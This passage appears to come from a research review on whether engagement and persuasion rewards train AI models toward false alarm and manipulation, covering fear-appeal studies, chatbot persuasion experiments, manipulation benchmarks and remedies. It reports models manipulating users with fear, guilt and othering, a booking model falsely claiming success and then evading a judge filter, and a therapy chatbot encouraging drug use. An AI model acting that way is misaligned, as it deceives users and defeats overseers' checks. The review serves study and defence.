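| Asked for a repeated act, such as regular exercise | 0.21 |
| Stressed both the severity of the danger and the reader's own risk | 0.39 |
| Stressed neither | 0.12 |

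A sales pitch for a scan, such as "This could be a brain bleed, but one scan would settle it", could meet all the conditions that favour persuasion. It stresses the reader's own risk, calls for a single act and promises that the act will work.

An effect of 0.29 is large enough to affect training. If people's responses follow bell curves, someone who received a fear appeal would be more persuaded than someone who didn't in about 58% of random pairings. If a developer trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on such pairings, the share of frightening messages would rise from 10% to about three-quarters at β = 0.1. However, in 21 samples that compared strong fear with moderate fear, the extra fear made no difference on average. That estimate is imprecise, but if it is right, a reward for persuasion would favour moderate alarm without pushing it to extremes.

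Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found a similar average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. This is weak confirmation, because they drew mostly on studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues had already used. Fear appeals had a larger effect when they included a claim that the recommended action would remove the danger (0.35) than when they didn't (0.18). Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.06 for the environment, so alarm from an assistant may persuade people most on health questions.

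The evidence that alarm changes people's intentions is stronger than the evidence that it changes their behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier review of eight samples that found no clear average effect on behaviour, although fear did work when people had confidence in the remedy. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

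Most of this research tested warnings about real dangers such as smoking and HIV, which were often justified, so it provides less evidence about false alarm. One result in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data is suggestive, though. In a 1974 experiment, frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect, while one about a fictional drug had a very large effect of 1.66 standard deviations. People had probably heard enough about marijuana to judge the warning, but they knew nothing about the invented drug. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar symptom is more like the people warned about the invented drug.

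These comparisons show that frightening messages persuade better than messages that arouse little or no fear, but not that fear works better than other methods. A model trained to persuade could also learn to use evidence, flattery or patient argument.

### What a reward for persuasion selects

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, tested many methods of persuasion at once in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The study covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight prompts.

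The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that were more psychological did worse than that basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

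The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score, much as Chai's app did for conversation length. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation, although the reward model scored only predicted persuasion. With models that companies had already trained heavily, the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

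Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Prompting for facts reduced it more in a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from 78% under other prompts to 62%, while the number of claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a typical conversation contained 22 claims, of which six or seven (about 30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

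The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that try to produce many facts apparently run out of accurate ones.

A later experiment supports the idea that quantity matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Alarm takes few words, so if it had been the chatbots' main advantage, they should have kept more of their lead under the limit.

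These experiments were about politics and didn't compare facts with fear directly, but they are still the best evidence of what an assistant would learn if it were rewarded for changing minds. It appears that it would learn to give people a lot of information. An assistant trained this way to sell brain scans might give the person with the ordinary headache a page of statistics about bleeds, clots and tumours without ever writing "Every minute matters."

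Such a page could still frighten readers. Listing ten rare causes in a row makes the danger seem greater than it is, even if every statement is true, unless the assistant also says how rare they are. This would also be escalation, even in dry language.

### Getting people to act

A company that sells something needs people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people would sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots changed both opinions and actions, but the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed actions most.

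In the second experiment, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan exactly how they would act (21.2) and building up from small commitments to larger ones (20.6). Stirring people's emotions and asking them to imagine regretting inaction both had effects between 16.2 and 20.6 points.

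A reward for signatures would therefore favour emotion over facts, but only a little. Suppose 10% of a model's messages use the emotional strategy and the rest use facts, and a developer gives a reward of 1 for each signature. The emotional strategy's signature rate is at most 4.4 percentage points higher, which is worth 0.044 in reward. At β = 0.1, its share of messages would rise to at most about 15%. The same reward would favour planning and small commitments slightly more than emotion, and neither requires alarm.

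The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but they increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. If buying a scan works the same way, rewarding an assistant for bookings would mainly train it to push people who were already worried. To amplify their fear, the assistant may need to do little more than agree with it and offer an appointment.

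Signing the petitions took only a minute and meant giving up some privacy. In a separate test with real money, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. This makes commercial use more plausible, though it doesn't show that emotion was responsible.

### Models that choose fear themselves

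Models often appeal to fear when researchers tell them to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of this behaviour with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that favoured one side.

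In both chatbot groups, the model had a hidden goal of steering the person towards one option. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one group. In the other, they left the tactics to the model but told it not to deceive anyone. A second language model then checked the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning" (turning people against another group). Models evidently make some appeals to fear without being told to, and training could amplify this.

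But the tactics didn't reliably work. In the public-policy conversations, manipulative replies were more than three times as common in the first group, yet the two groups changed their beliefs and behaviour about equally. Explicit instructions to manipulate did increase some changes of belief about investments and supplements, but the researchers hadn't counted tactics in those conversations, so fear may not have caused the increase.

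People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it used othering or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. (An earlier version of the paper gave different correlations because of an error in filtering the data.) These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations without adjusting for the number of tests. But the result for othering fits the finding that Upworthy's readers clicked more on negative headlines about rival groups.

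A model's tendency to use fear therefore isn't evidence that fear persuades people. Gemini presumably learned from its training text that people often try to persuade others by scaring them. If fear does put people off, rewarding Gemini for successful persuasion could make it use fear less.

### Whether the effect lasts

A single persuasive conversation can affect opinions for weeks. In the 2025 chatbot experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. The effects of fear appeals may last at least as well. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that average effects were no smaller in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later than in those measured on the same day. These samples came from different studies with different messages, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly the effect of any one message fades.

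An assistant talks to the same person again and again, so repetition matters more than the lasting effect of one message. People may habituate, or respond less to something as they get used to it. Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include three experiments that compared one exposure to a fear appeal with several. In one, the effect fell from 0.37 after one exposure to 0.10 after several. In another, it fell from 0.22 after one exposure to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. In the third, the fear appeal did worse than the comparison after one exposure, and slightly worse again after more. All three point towards habituation, but each sample had only 27 to 60 people, so the differences could be due to chance. Upworthy's falling click rates and users' complaints about ChatGPT's teasers also suggest that people tire of a style, though neither style relied mainly on alarm.

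Sensational writing may also reduce trust. *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026) showed 203 adults mock social media posts that were either true or false and written either plainly or as clickbait. Participants found the clickbait posts less truthful and credible, and said they were less likely to like, comment on or share them. The harm was greatest for true posts. If the same is true of assistants, sensational wording would do the most damage to accurate warnings.

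The participants only reported what they would do with invented posts, and they said they were unlikely to interact with any of them. The experiment also measured reactions to a style at only one point in time, so it can't show whether trust keeps falling when people see that style repeatedly.

*The Importance of An Honest Headline* (2026), from IIITH, a research institute in Hyderabad, reports that readers distrust articles with clickbait headlines and also spend less time on them. This could explain how the same headline can get more clicks but less reading time.

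### When the long-run cost restrains escalation

If people tire of alarm and trust it less, a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to avoid it. How strong a reason depends roughly on whether

gain today < chance of noticing × chance of leaving × value of future use

The chance of noticing is the chance that a user realises the alarm was false, and the chance of leaving is the chance that a user who has realised this leaves. If any of the three terms on the right is small, false alarms can remain profitable.

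A company's tests account for future use only if they run for long enough. Suppose one version of an assistant raises one false alarm a day. The alarm adds three messages per user on the first day, and habituation halves that gain each day. Lost trust reduces use by half a message per user per day. After a week, the alarming version is ahead by a total of about 2.5 messages per user. It breaks even on about the twelfth day, and after a month it is behind by nine. The company would therefore release the alarming version after a one-week A/B test but reject it after a month-long one.

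Habituation also limits alarming language less than one might expect, because people get used to a particular style. Once "Every minute matters" stops working, retraining on recent data can produce a phrase that still works. New users who haven't seen the old phrase also keep arriving. The damage to trust may last longer, since new wording won't necessarily win back someone who has learned to distrust an assistant.

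Some users can't easily leave, even if they notice. Their employer may have chosen the assistant, or the assistant may hold years of their notes and conversations. Someone in love with a companion chatbot may put up with a great deal before deleting it. For these users, dissatisfaction could grow for a long time before it affected retention.

Other users never find out that they were misled. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a 2026 study of training people to spot clickbait, describes how deceptive headlines disappoint readers because the story doesn't match. But someone whose headache passes after a needless warning may be grateful for it, especially if it came with a remedy that seems to have worked. Fear appeals also persuade best when they promise an effective remedy, so the most persuasive false alarms may be among the hardest to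 recognise.

When one company loses people's trust, other companies can lose some too. AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) describes an Australian study in which 55 adults recorded 1,564 pieces of online content and judged 322 of them false, misleading or untrustworthy. Clickbait-style headlines from mainstream news outlets were among the most common sources of such content. If one outlet's headlines make readers suspicious of news in general, its rivals lose trust too, while it keeps the extra clicks. This may help explain why ordinary news headlines have steadily become more like clickbait, as the Max Planck Society describes, despite the risk to trust in journalism. Assistants could face the same problem if people who were misled by one came to distrust them all.

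An alarming style can increase total messages even when most people dislike it, if a small group of users is susceptible. Suppose 95% of users send one message fewer because of the style, while the other 5% become anxious and send 30 more. The average rises by about half a message per user. Measuring whether each user returns would give the anxious users less influence, because each person counts only once. But Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that a model can learn to treat susceptible users differently, in which case it could frighten them without putting off anyone else.

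In Vijaykumar's experiment, people who knew less about how news media work were more likely to find clickbait credible, and the drop in engagement came mainly from people who knew more. If sceptical people are also the first to leave an AI assistant, the company's A/B tests will become misleading. Suppose an assistant has 800 sceptical users and 200 susceptible ones, and half the sceptics leave. The susceptible share rises from 20% to 33%, so alarm will look more popular in the next test than in the last one, even though no user's preferences have changed.

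## How can one tell whether the reward caused the tone?

An assistant that tells someone with an ordinary headache that every minute matters may have learned that tone from a reward for engagement or from something else in its training, and the reply would look the same either way. To find the cause, researchers have to compare models whose training differs only in the reward.

### Other sources of an alarming reply

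The model may have learned the tone in pretraining. Web pages about headaches often mention brain tumours, and a model that imitates them will too. If so, a copy of the model saved before developers added the engagement reward should already have the tone. Yang and colleagues found a good deal of sycophancy at that stage.

The tone may also come from the system prompt. A prompt that asks for a vivid or devoted character can make a model write dramatically when it otherwise would not. Anyone who can remove the prompt can check this, as the researcher who investigated ChatGPT's teasers did.

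Safety training is harder to rule out as the cause, because developers have good reason to penalize a missed emergency more than a needless scare. If training penalizes a missed brain bleed 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the model scores best by warning whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds about one in 1,000. It may then frighten many people with ordinary headaches, even if nobody measured engagement. But safety training should teach the model to send people to a doctor, which tends to end the conversation, while a reward for the number of messages should teach it to keep them talking. Safety training also gives the model no reason to dramatize problems that pose no danger, such as a bad haircut.

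A model may be matching the user's tone. Researchers can test this by describing the same symptoms to it once calmly and once in a panic. Users can also draw out stronger language by pressing for it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about a job offer. The model began with a balanced comparison, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer." Even when a model is imitating the user, the reward may still be a cause, because training on a reward can make a model imitate users more closely.

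Finally, urgent replies can become more common in a company's logs because more users are describing symptoms that warrant urgency, for example during an outbreak. Asking every model the same questions rules out this explanation.

### A reward with no user in it

A model's language may become more forceful during training for reasons unrelated to engagement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas without users rating or clicking on its answers. The 156 dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. For each dilemma, the model wrote groups of eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared all 28 pairs in each group, in both orders, and the arguments it chose received more reward.

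The researchers found that the model's arguments used words such as "must" and "should" more often in its second pass through the dilemmas than in its first, an increase of 1.01 standard deviations. Words that explain or concede, such as "because" and "though", became rarer. On a separate set of everyday requests for advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% before training to 6.2% after. The model became more decisive, but its judgment did not improve. It sided with the person telling the story about as often as before and did slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables.

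Giving a firm verdict is different from sounding alarmed, and words such as "may" and "might" also became more common. Still, if the same change had appeared in a product trained on clicks, many people would have blamed that training.

The reward seems to have caused much of the change. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the eight arguments within each group and estimated how much reward went with each feature of the wording. "Must" and "should" went with more reward than any other feature. Among the features with a clear link to reward, 82% changed in the direction linked to higher reward. But bullet points became more common even though they were linked to slightly lower reward, and answers grew longer despite a penalty for length. A style can therefore spread during training without being rewarded itself.

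This reward depended partly on style, since the judging criteria included whether an argument persuaded its audience, made a successful emotional appeal and kept a proportionate tone. Different criteria might have produced a different tone. The researchers also trained only one small model, and trained each version of it once.

Examples in a prompt changed the tone even more than training did. When the researchers gave the original model four carefully chosen examples, only 0.1% of its replies to the requests for advice were indirect.

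### A test in five steps

To separate the effect of an engagement reward from these other causes, a company could do the following:

1. Write pairs of replies that state the same facts at about the same length and differ only in urgency.
2. Score both replies in each pair with the reward model.
3. Train several copies of one model that differ only in the weight on the engagement signal.
4. Save each copy at regular checkpoints and measure the tone of its answers to a fixed set of questions.
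5. Run an A/B test to see whether real users respond to urgency as the reward model predicts.

One reply in a pair might be "Most headaches like this pass within a day. See a doctor if yours lasts more than three." The other might be "Don't take chances. Most headaches like this pass within a day, but if yours lasts more than three, you must see a doctor." The set should also include pairs that differ in something else, such as formality, to show how much any change of wording affects the score. If a company already has many replies to each question, it can instead estimate the reward for urgency as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did for "must". But urgent replies may also be longer or more detailed, and well-matched pairs keep those differences out of the comparison.

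In the third step, the copies should share the same starting model, data and other rewards, as in Meta's comparison of three weights on hearts. A larger weight tends to push a model further from its starting behaviour, which could change its tone whatever the signal contains. The company can check this with a placebo, by training more copies on data shuffled so that each reply is paired with a different reply's engagement record. If their tone changes just as much, the users' behaviour isn't the cause.

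The company then looks for a dose-response pattern, in which more weight on the signal leads to more alarm.

The A/B test shows whether the reward model correctly predicts how users respond. If they don't respond more to the urgent replies, the prediction is wrong, and a more accurate reward model should remove the alarmed tone. The test should use harmless subjects, such as phone batteries, so that it doesn't frighten people about their health. It may also need repeating in other countries, because Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between Britain, the United States and India in their manipulation experiments.

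### What the results might look like

Suppose the urgent reply in each pair earns 0.4 more engagement reward on average. The company trains four copies of a model at β = 0.1, with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on that reward, then asks each copy 1,000 questions about ordinary headaches. The first column of results in this invented example shows the share of exaggerated replies predicted by the formula for training with a KL penalty. The other two show results that would count against the hypothesis.

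| Weight on engagement | The reward increases alarm | Alarm has another source | The reward reduces alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 30% | 2% |

In the middle case, the finished product exaggerates in 30% of its replies, but the copy trained without the engagement reward exaggerates just as much. Something else must therefore be the cause, perhaps safety training. Someone who saw only the finished product might easily blame the engagement reward.

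With 1,000 replies from each copy, a rise from 10% to 14% is unlikely to be due to chance in which replies were sampled. But two copies trained with the same weight can also differ, because training involves random choices. The company should train several copies at each weight and check whether copies trained with different weights differ more than copies trained with the same weight.

The paired test and the training test may give conflicting results. If replies become more alarming as the reward's weight increases, but the reward model doesn't score urgent replies higher, the reward is probably still the cause, but indirectly. For example, it may score long replies higher, and long replies may list more diseases. If the reward model does score urgent replies higher but the tone doesn't change as the weight increases, another reward may be cancelling the effect.

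The company should also test the model with questions about sudden, severe headaches. If urgent replies to these rise from 80% to 95% while exaggerated replies to ordinary headaches stay at 10%, the model has become better at recognising danger, which isn't escalation.

### Measuring urgency

Word lists take little effort to apply and give the same result every time, but they can mislead. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues allowed for the growing length of the arguments, the rise in "must" and "should" shrank from 1.01 to 0.26 standard deviations. Adverbs of time, a class that includes "now" and "immediately", rose by 73%. A simple count of urgent words might have treated this as rising urgency, but a philosopher who writes "now consider the consequences" isn't telling readers to hurry.

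A classifier trained on human-labelled examples can take context into account. But if most of the urgent examples are about illness, it may learn to recognise illness instead of urgency. Matched pairs are a good check for this, since both replies are on the same topic.

AI judges can read whole conversations, but they can disagree widely about how common a behaviour is. In the moral argument study, the small model judged that 5.2% of its original replies accepted the user's framing of a problem, while a larger model put the figure at 54.3% for nearly the same replies. Both found an increase after training, so the researchers trusted the direction of the change but not its level. A company should use the same judge for every copy and hide from it which copy wrote each reply. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same conversation. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had GPT-5.6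 Luna judge 240 conversations three times, all three verdicts matched for 82.5% of them.

People also disagree. When four or five experts judged the same conversations for ImpactBench, pairs agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the behaviour. Asking people whether a reply is manipulative doesn't reveal how it affects them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users recognised manipulative design but reported that it still influenced them.

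None of these methods shows by itself whether the urgency fits the facts. One way to check is to collect two ratings on the same scale. Doctors read only the user's message and rate how urgently that person needs help. Other raters read only the reply and rate how urgent it sounds. If the doctors give an ordinary headache 1 out of 10 and the raters give the reply 8, the reply overstates the urgency by 7 points.

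Overshoots and undershoots need separate totals. An assistant that overshoots by 7 on one question and undershoots by 7 on the next has an average error of zero, but it has frightened one person and falsely reassured another. If doctors disagree about a case, a reply should count as escalation only if it sounds more urgent than the most cautious doctor thought necessary.

### What existing benchmarks cover

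A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models for dark patterns, using prompts written to provoke them. HumaneBench, also from 2025, tests whether models protect users' wellbeing. Built In describes its developer, Building Humane Technology, as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, and ForkLog reports the benchmark's first results. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for manipulation over several turns of conversation. ImpactBench, also from 2026, combines material from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench.

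| Benchmark | What it scores | Main result | Does it cover unwarranted alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues | Six dark patterns, including sycophancy and false friendship | Dark patterns in 48% of conversations, across 14 models | No |
| HumaneBench, as reported by ForkLog | Care for users' wellbeing, with and without instructions to ignore it | 10 of 15 models became harmful when told to ignore it | Only indirectly |
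| CogManip, by Yue and colleagues | 15 manipulation strategies | False urgency averaged below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, across 13 models | Partly |
| ImpactBench, by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 809 helpful or harmful behaviours | Ten models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful one in 53.1% | It has no separate category for it |

CogManip comes closest to measuring alarm. It defines false urgency as groundless panic about time limits, scarcity or missed opportunities, and it includes hints of catastrophe under emotional blackmail. Both strategies had low average scores, even though the researchers gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told the AI judge not to give zeros lightly. Flattery and excessive empathy scored above 3. The scores are rough, however, because the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.459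 with human ones, after the researchers adjusted for differences in how strictly people scored.

CogManip could also miss alarm that an engagement reward might produce, because its judge looks for a strategy that the model plans in its private reasoning and then carries out. A model that has become more alarmist through training may have no such plan.

DarkBench found "user retention" in 77% of the relevant conversations, but it uses that term for building a false sense of friendship, not for prolonging conversations. The models it tested are now old. ImpactBench tested much newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On its metrics adapted from HumaneBench, the models avoided the harmful behaviour only 34% of the time. They avoided messages that might draw the user into further conversation in only 1.7% of tests.

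These figures don't show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke it. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations found significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of them.

ImpactBench's health criteria include referring people to emergency care when their condition warrants it. A benchmark that tested only this would give full marks to an assistant that sent everyone to hospital, so it also needs a test for needless referrals. Outside experts can propose new metrics to ImpactBench, and one of them could submit such a test.

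Benchmarks usually test finished models, so they can't show which part of the training caused a behaviour. Yue and colleagues changed the instructions for two models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, its score for creating dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36. GPT-5.4's ability to sway the simulated user hardly changed. An engagement goal in a prompt can therefore make some models more manipulative without any training on engagement.

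Simulated users also can't show whether a tactic works on people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks alone are not enough to evaluate manipulation, because its success depends on how a real person responds. A good score also doesn't rule out harm to a few users, since a model can target susceptible people, as those trained by Williams and colleagues did.

### What companies know and outsiders can check

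Only the companies can run the full test on their own products. They have the reward models, the weights on each reward and the copies of the model saved during training. They also know which candidate models lost their A/B tests. A winner more alarming than every rejected candidate would be a strong clue, but outsiders see only the winner. Companies can also connect a reply to what the user did next, such as returning the following day or buying something.

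Outside researchers can still test parts of the hypothesis. With ordinary access to a model, they can send it the same questions every week, in both calm and frightened wording, and record when the tone changes. They should test the consumer app as well as the programming interface that developers use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, who tested only the programming interface, note that system prompts, memory and safeguards may substantially alter how a product behaves.

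Outsiders can use openly available models and reward models to carry out every step except the A/B test on real users. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to test sycophancy, and the same method would work for urgent and calm replies. The results would show how such rewards can affect a model's tone, but not how any particular company's reward has affected it.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of 119,890 judgements by 23,404 people on 28 models. If they had the text of the conversations, researchers could also check whether people prefer the more urgent of two answers to the same question. This would be evidence about ratings, but not about clicks or return visits.

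If users donated their conversation logs, researchers could check whether people write back more often after an urgent reply than after a calm reply to a similar question. This comparison would be weaker than an A/B test, though, because people who get urgent replies may have more serious problems.

A company could also let outsiders run the paired test without handing over its reward model. Researchers would submit pairs of replies, and the company would send back the two scores. The researchers would need to know how much weight those scores carry in training, because even a reward model that scores urgent replies much higher has no effect on the assistant if that weight is zero.

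## What reduces escalation?

Companies can reduce escalation at several points, from setting the training reward to deciding whether to release a model, and laws can require some of these measures. Most of the remedies below reduce only one form of escalation, and a carelessly designed one can stop an assistant from warning people in real danger.

### Limiting the influence of user signals

The simplest remedy is to give user signals little weight in training. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues saw the model say goodbye in turn after turn when predicted hearts had a weight of 0.3, but not when they had a weight of 0.1. They found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit over-optimization. But even the lower weight produced more farewells and more safety violations than no weight at all.

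Giving the signal a low weight slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because shifts too small for staff to notice can add up over several updates. The company should therefore compare each new model with both the model it will replace and one from before the company started using the signal.

Han and colleagues also propose counting the user signal only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score, although they didn't test this. The invented example below shows why it might help. A company weights helpfulness at 0.7 and predicted hearts at 0.3. It compares adding the weighted scores with a rule that ignores hearts when helpfulness is below 0.5.

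| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Total if the company adds them | Total if hearts need helpfulness of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question plainly | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Says an affectionate goodbye too early | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Under the rule, charm can't make up for a poor answer. But the rule depends on how well the score measures helpfulness. A long list of rare and frightening causes of headaches may look thorough, pass the threshold and receive the full engagement reward.

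A company can also strengthen the KL penalty, which limits how far training can shift the tone. But the penalty limits every kind of change, including improvements in accuracy. It also doesn't reduce alarm already present in the starting model. Meta used a KL penalty throughout its experiment, and the goodbyes still appeared.

The average KL divergence can also hide a drastic change for a few users, because a moderate change for all users can produce the same average. Suppose training raises the share of harmful replies from 1% to 99%, but only for 2% of users. The divergence for those users is about 4.5, but the average over all users is only 0.09. The average would be about the same if alarming replies had risen from 10% to 25% for everyone.

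### Penalizing alarm without suppressing warnings

Developers can reduce alarm more directly by training a classifier to recognize urgent language and subtracting points for it. But if the classifier doesn't account for the facts of the case, it will also penalize justified warnings.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a headache and 10 of them need urgent care. At first, the assistant gives an urgent warning to 95% of those 10 people and to 10% of the other 990. The developer then subtracts 0.2 from the reward for every urgent warning, at β = 0.1, and changes nothing else.

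| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| People frightened needlessly, out of 990 | 99 | 15 |
| People who need an urgent warning and don't get one, out of 10 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The penalty prevents 84 people from being frightened, but it also means that about two more people with a possible brain bleed aren't told to call for help. Average ratings would probably improve, because very few people miss a warning they needed, and those who do don't yet know they needed it.

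A better penalty would depend on the gap between how urgent a reply sounds and how urgent the case is, whether the reply understates or exaggerates. Doctors, or a model that has learned from them, would have to judge the urgency of the training cases. The penalty would also have to allow conditional warnings when users leave out important details, and a crude classifier might well count those warnings as alarm.

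Developers still have to decide how many people they are willing to frighten needlessly to avoid missing one emergency, and the right number will be different for headaches than for phone batteries.

User reactions are a poor guide to when an assistant should warn or refuse, because people are rarely delighted by either. Han and colleagues tried to correct their reward model's bias against refusals by filtering the training data with a safety classifier. The filter made only a marginal difference, so they relied on a separate safety reward. A company that trains on users' reactions therefore probably needs a separate reward for necessary warnings.

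### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues found in simulations that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback produced manipulative models. They tried two common safeguards, but the results were worse than they expected.

They first mixed two public collections of safety examples into each round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But the models scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety examples had worked, even though the therapy chatbot was still encouraging some users to take drugs.

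The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour.
- The judge received a longer set of written principles.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed any conversation that scored above 2.
- The researchers used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do, instead of discarding them.

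Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and using versions together didn't add up their benefits. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which also avoided a bad rating and was harder for the judge to recognise as a trick.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from training on the borderline ones that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm because it was subtle.

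The same could happen with alarm. If a judge rejects replies that contain phrases like "Every minute matters", a model might switch to a calmly worded list of rare diseases that frightens the reader just as much.

Letting the model reason before it replies didn't help either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning first, the reasoning almost never led to a safer answer and usually presented the harmful reply as good for the user. The researchers hadn't trained the model to reason this way, so a model with such training might do better.

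These experiments used small models from 2024. A modern judge would probably catch more harmful behaviour, but the assistant it judged would also be more capable and could presumably find subtler ways to win approval. The researchers found that harmful behaviour may appear only in conversations like those used in training, which only the developer can fully reproduce. The clearest practical lesson is that outsiders who run a general benchmark may miss this behaviour entirely.

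### Ratings after the outcome is known

Another approach replaces the signal instead of restraining it. Liang and colleagues did this with their shopping chatbot through reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A model simulates the outcome of the user's decision, and the evaluator sees that outcome before rating the assistant.

The method works because an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen:

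immediate rating = average value of the outcomes the user expects

hindsight rating = average value of the outcomes the simulator predicts

Giving the user false hopes can raise an assistant's immediate rating but not its hindsight rating, because the simulator is given the user's decision but not the conversation. The simulator may still model the world inaccurately, but the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user.

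Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the chatbot on ratings from simulated users, one on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. They then tested both versions on 200 people, in ten scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
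| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction with the two chatbots was almost identical, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have shown the company which one was better. The researchers trained only on shopping conversations, but the hindsight version also did better than the original model on tests of truthfulness and sycophancy.

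This is strong evidence against false reassurance, at least in shopping. It is much weaker evidence about alarm, because people who decided not to buy anything received no further information, and their decision counted as zero. If a chatbot had frightened someone out of buying a good television, that person would never have learned that it was good.

To catch false alarms, a simulation would have to show people what would have happened if they had ignored the warning. Someone who is grateful for a clear brain scan might rate the assistant differently after learning that the headache would have gone away by evening anyway. The simulation would also need to produce brain bleeds at a realistic rate. If it produced them too often, hindsight ratings would reward the false alarms they were supposed to discourage.

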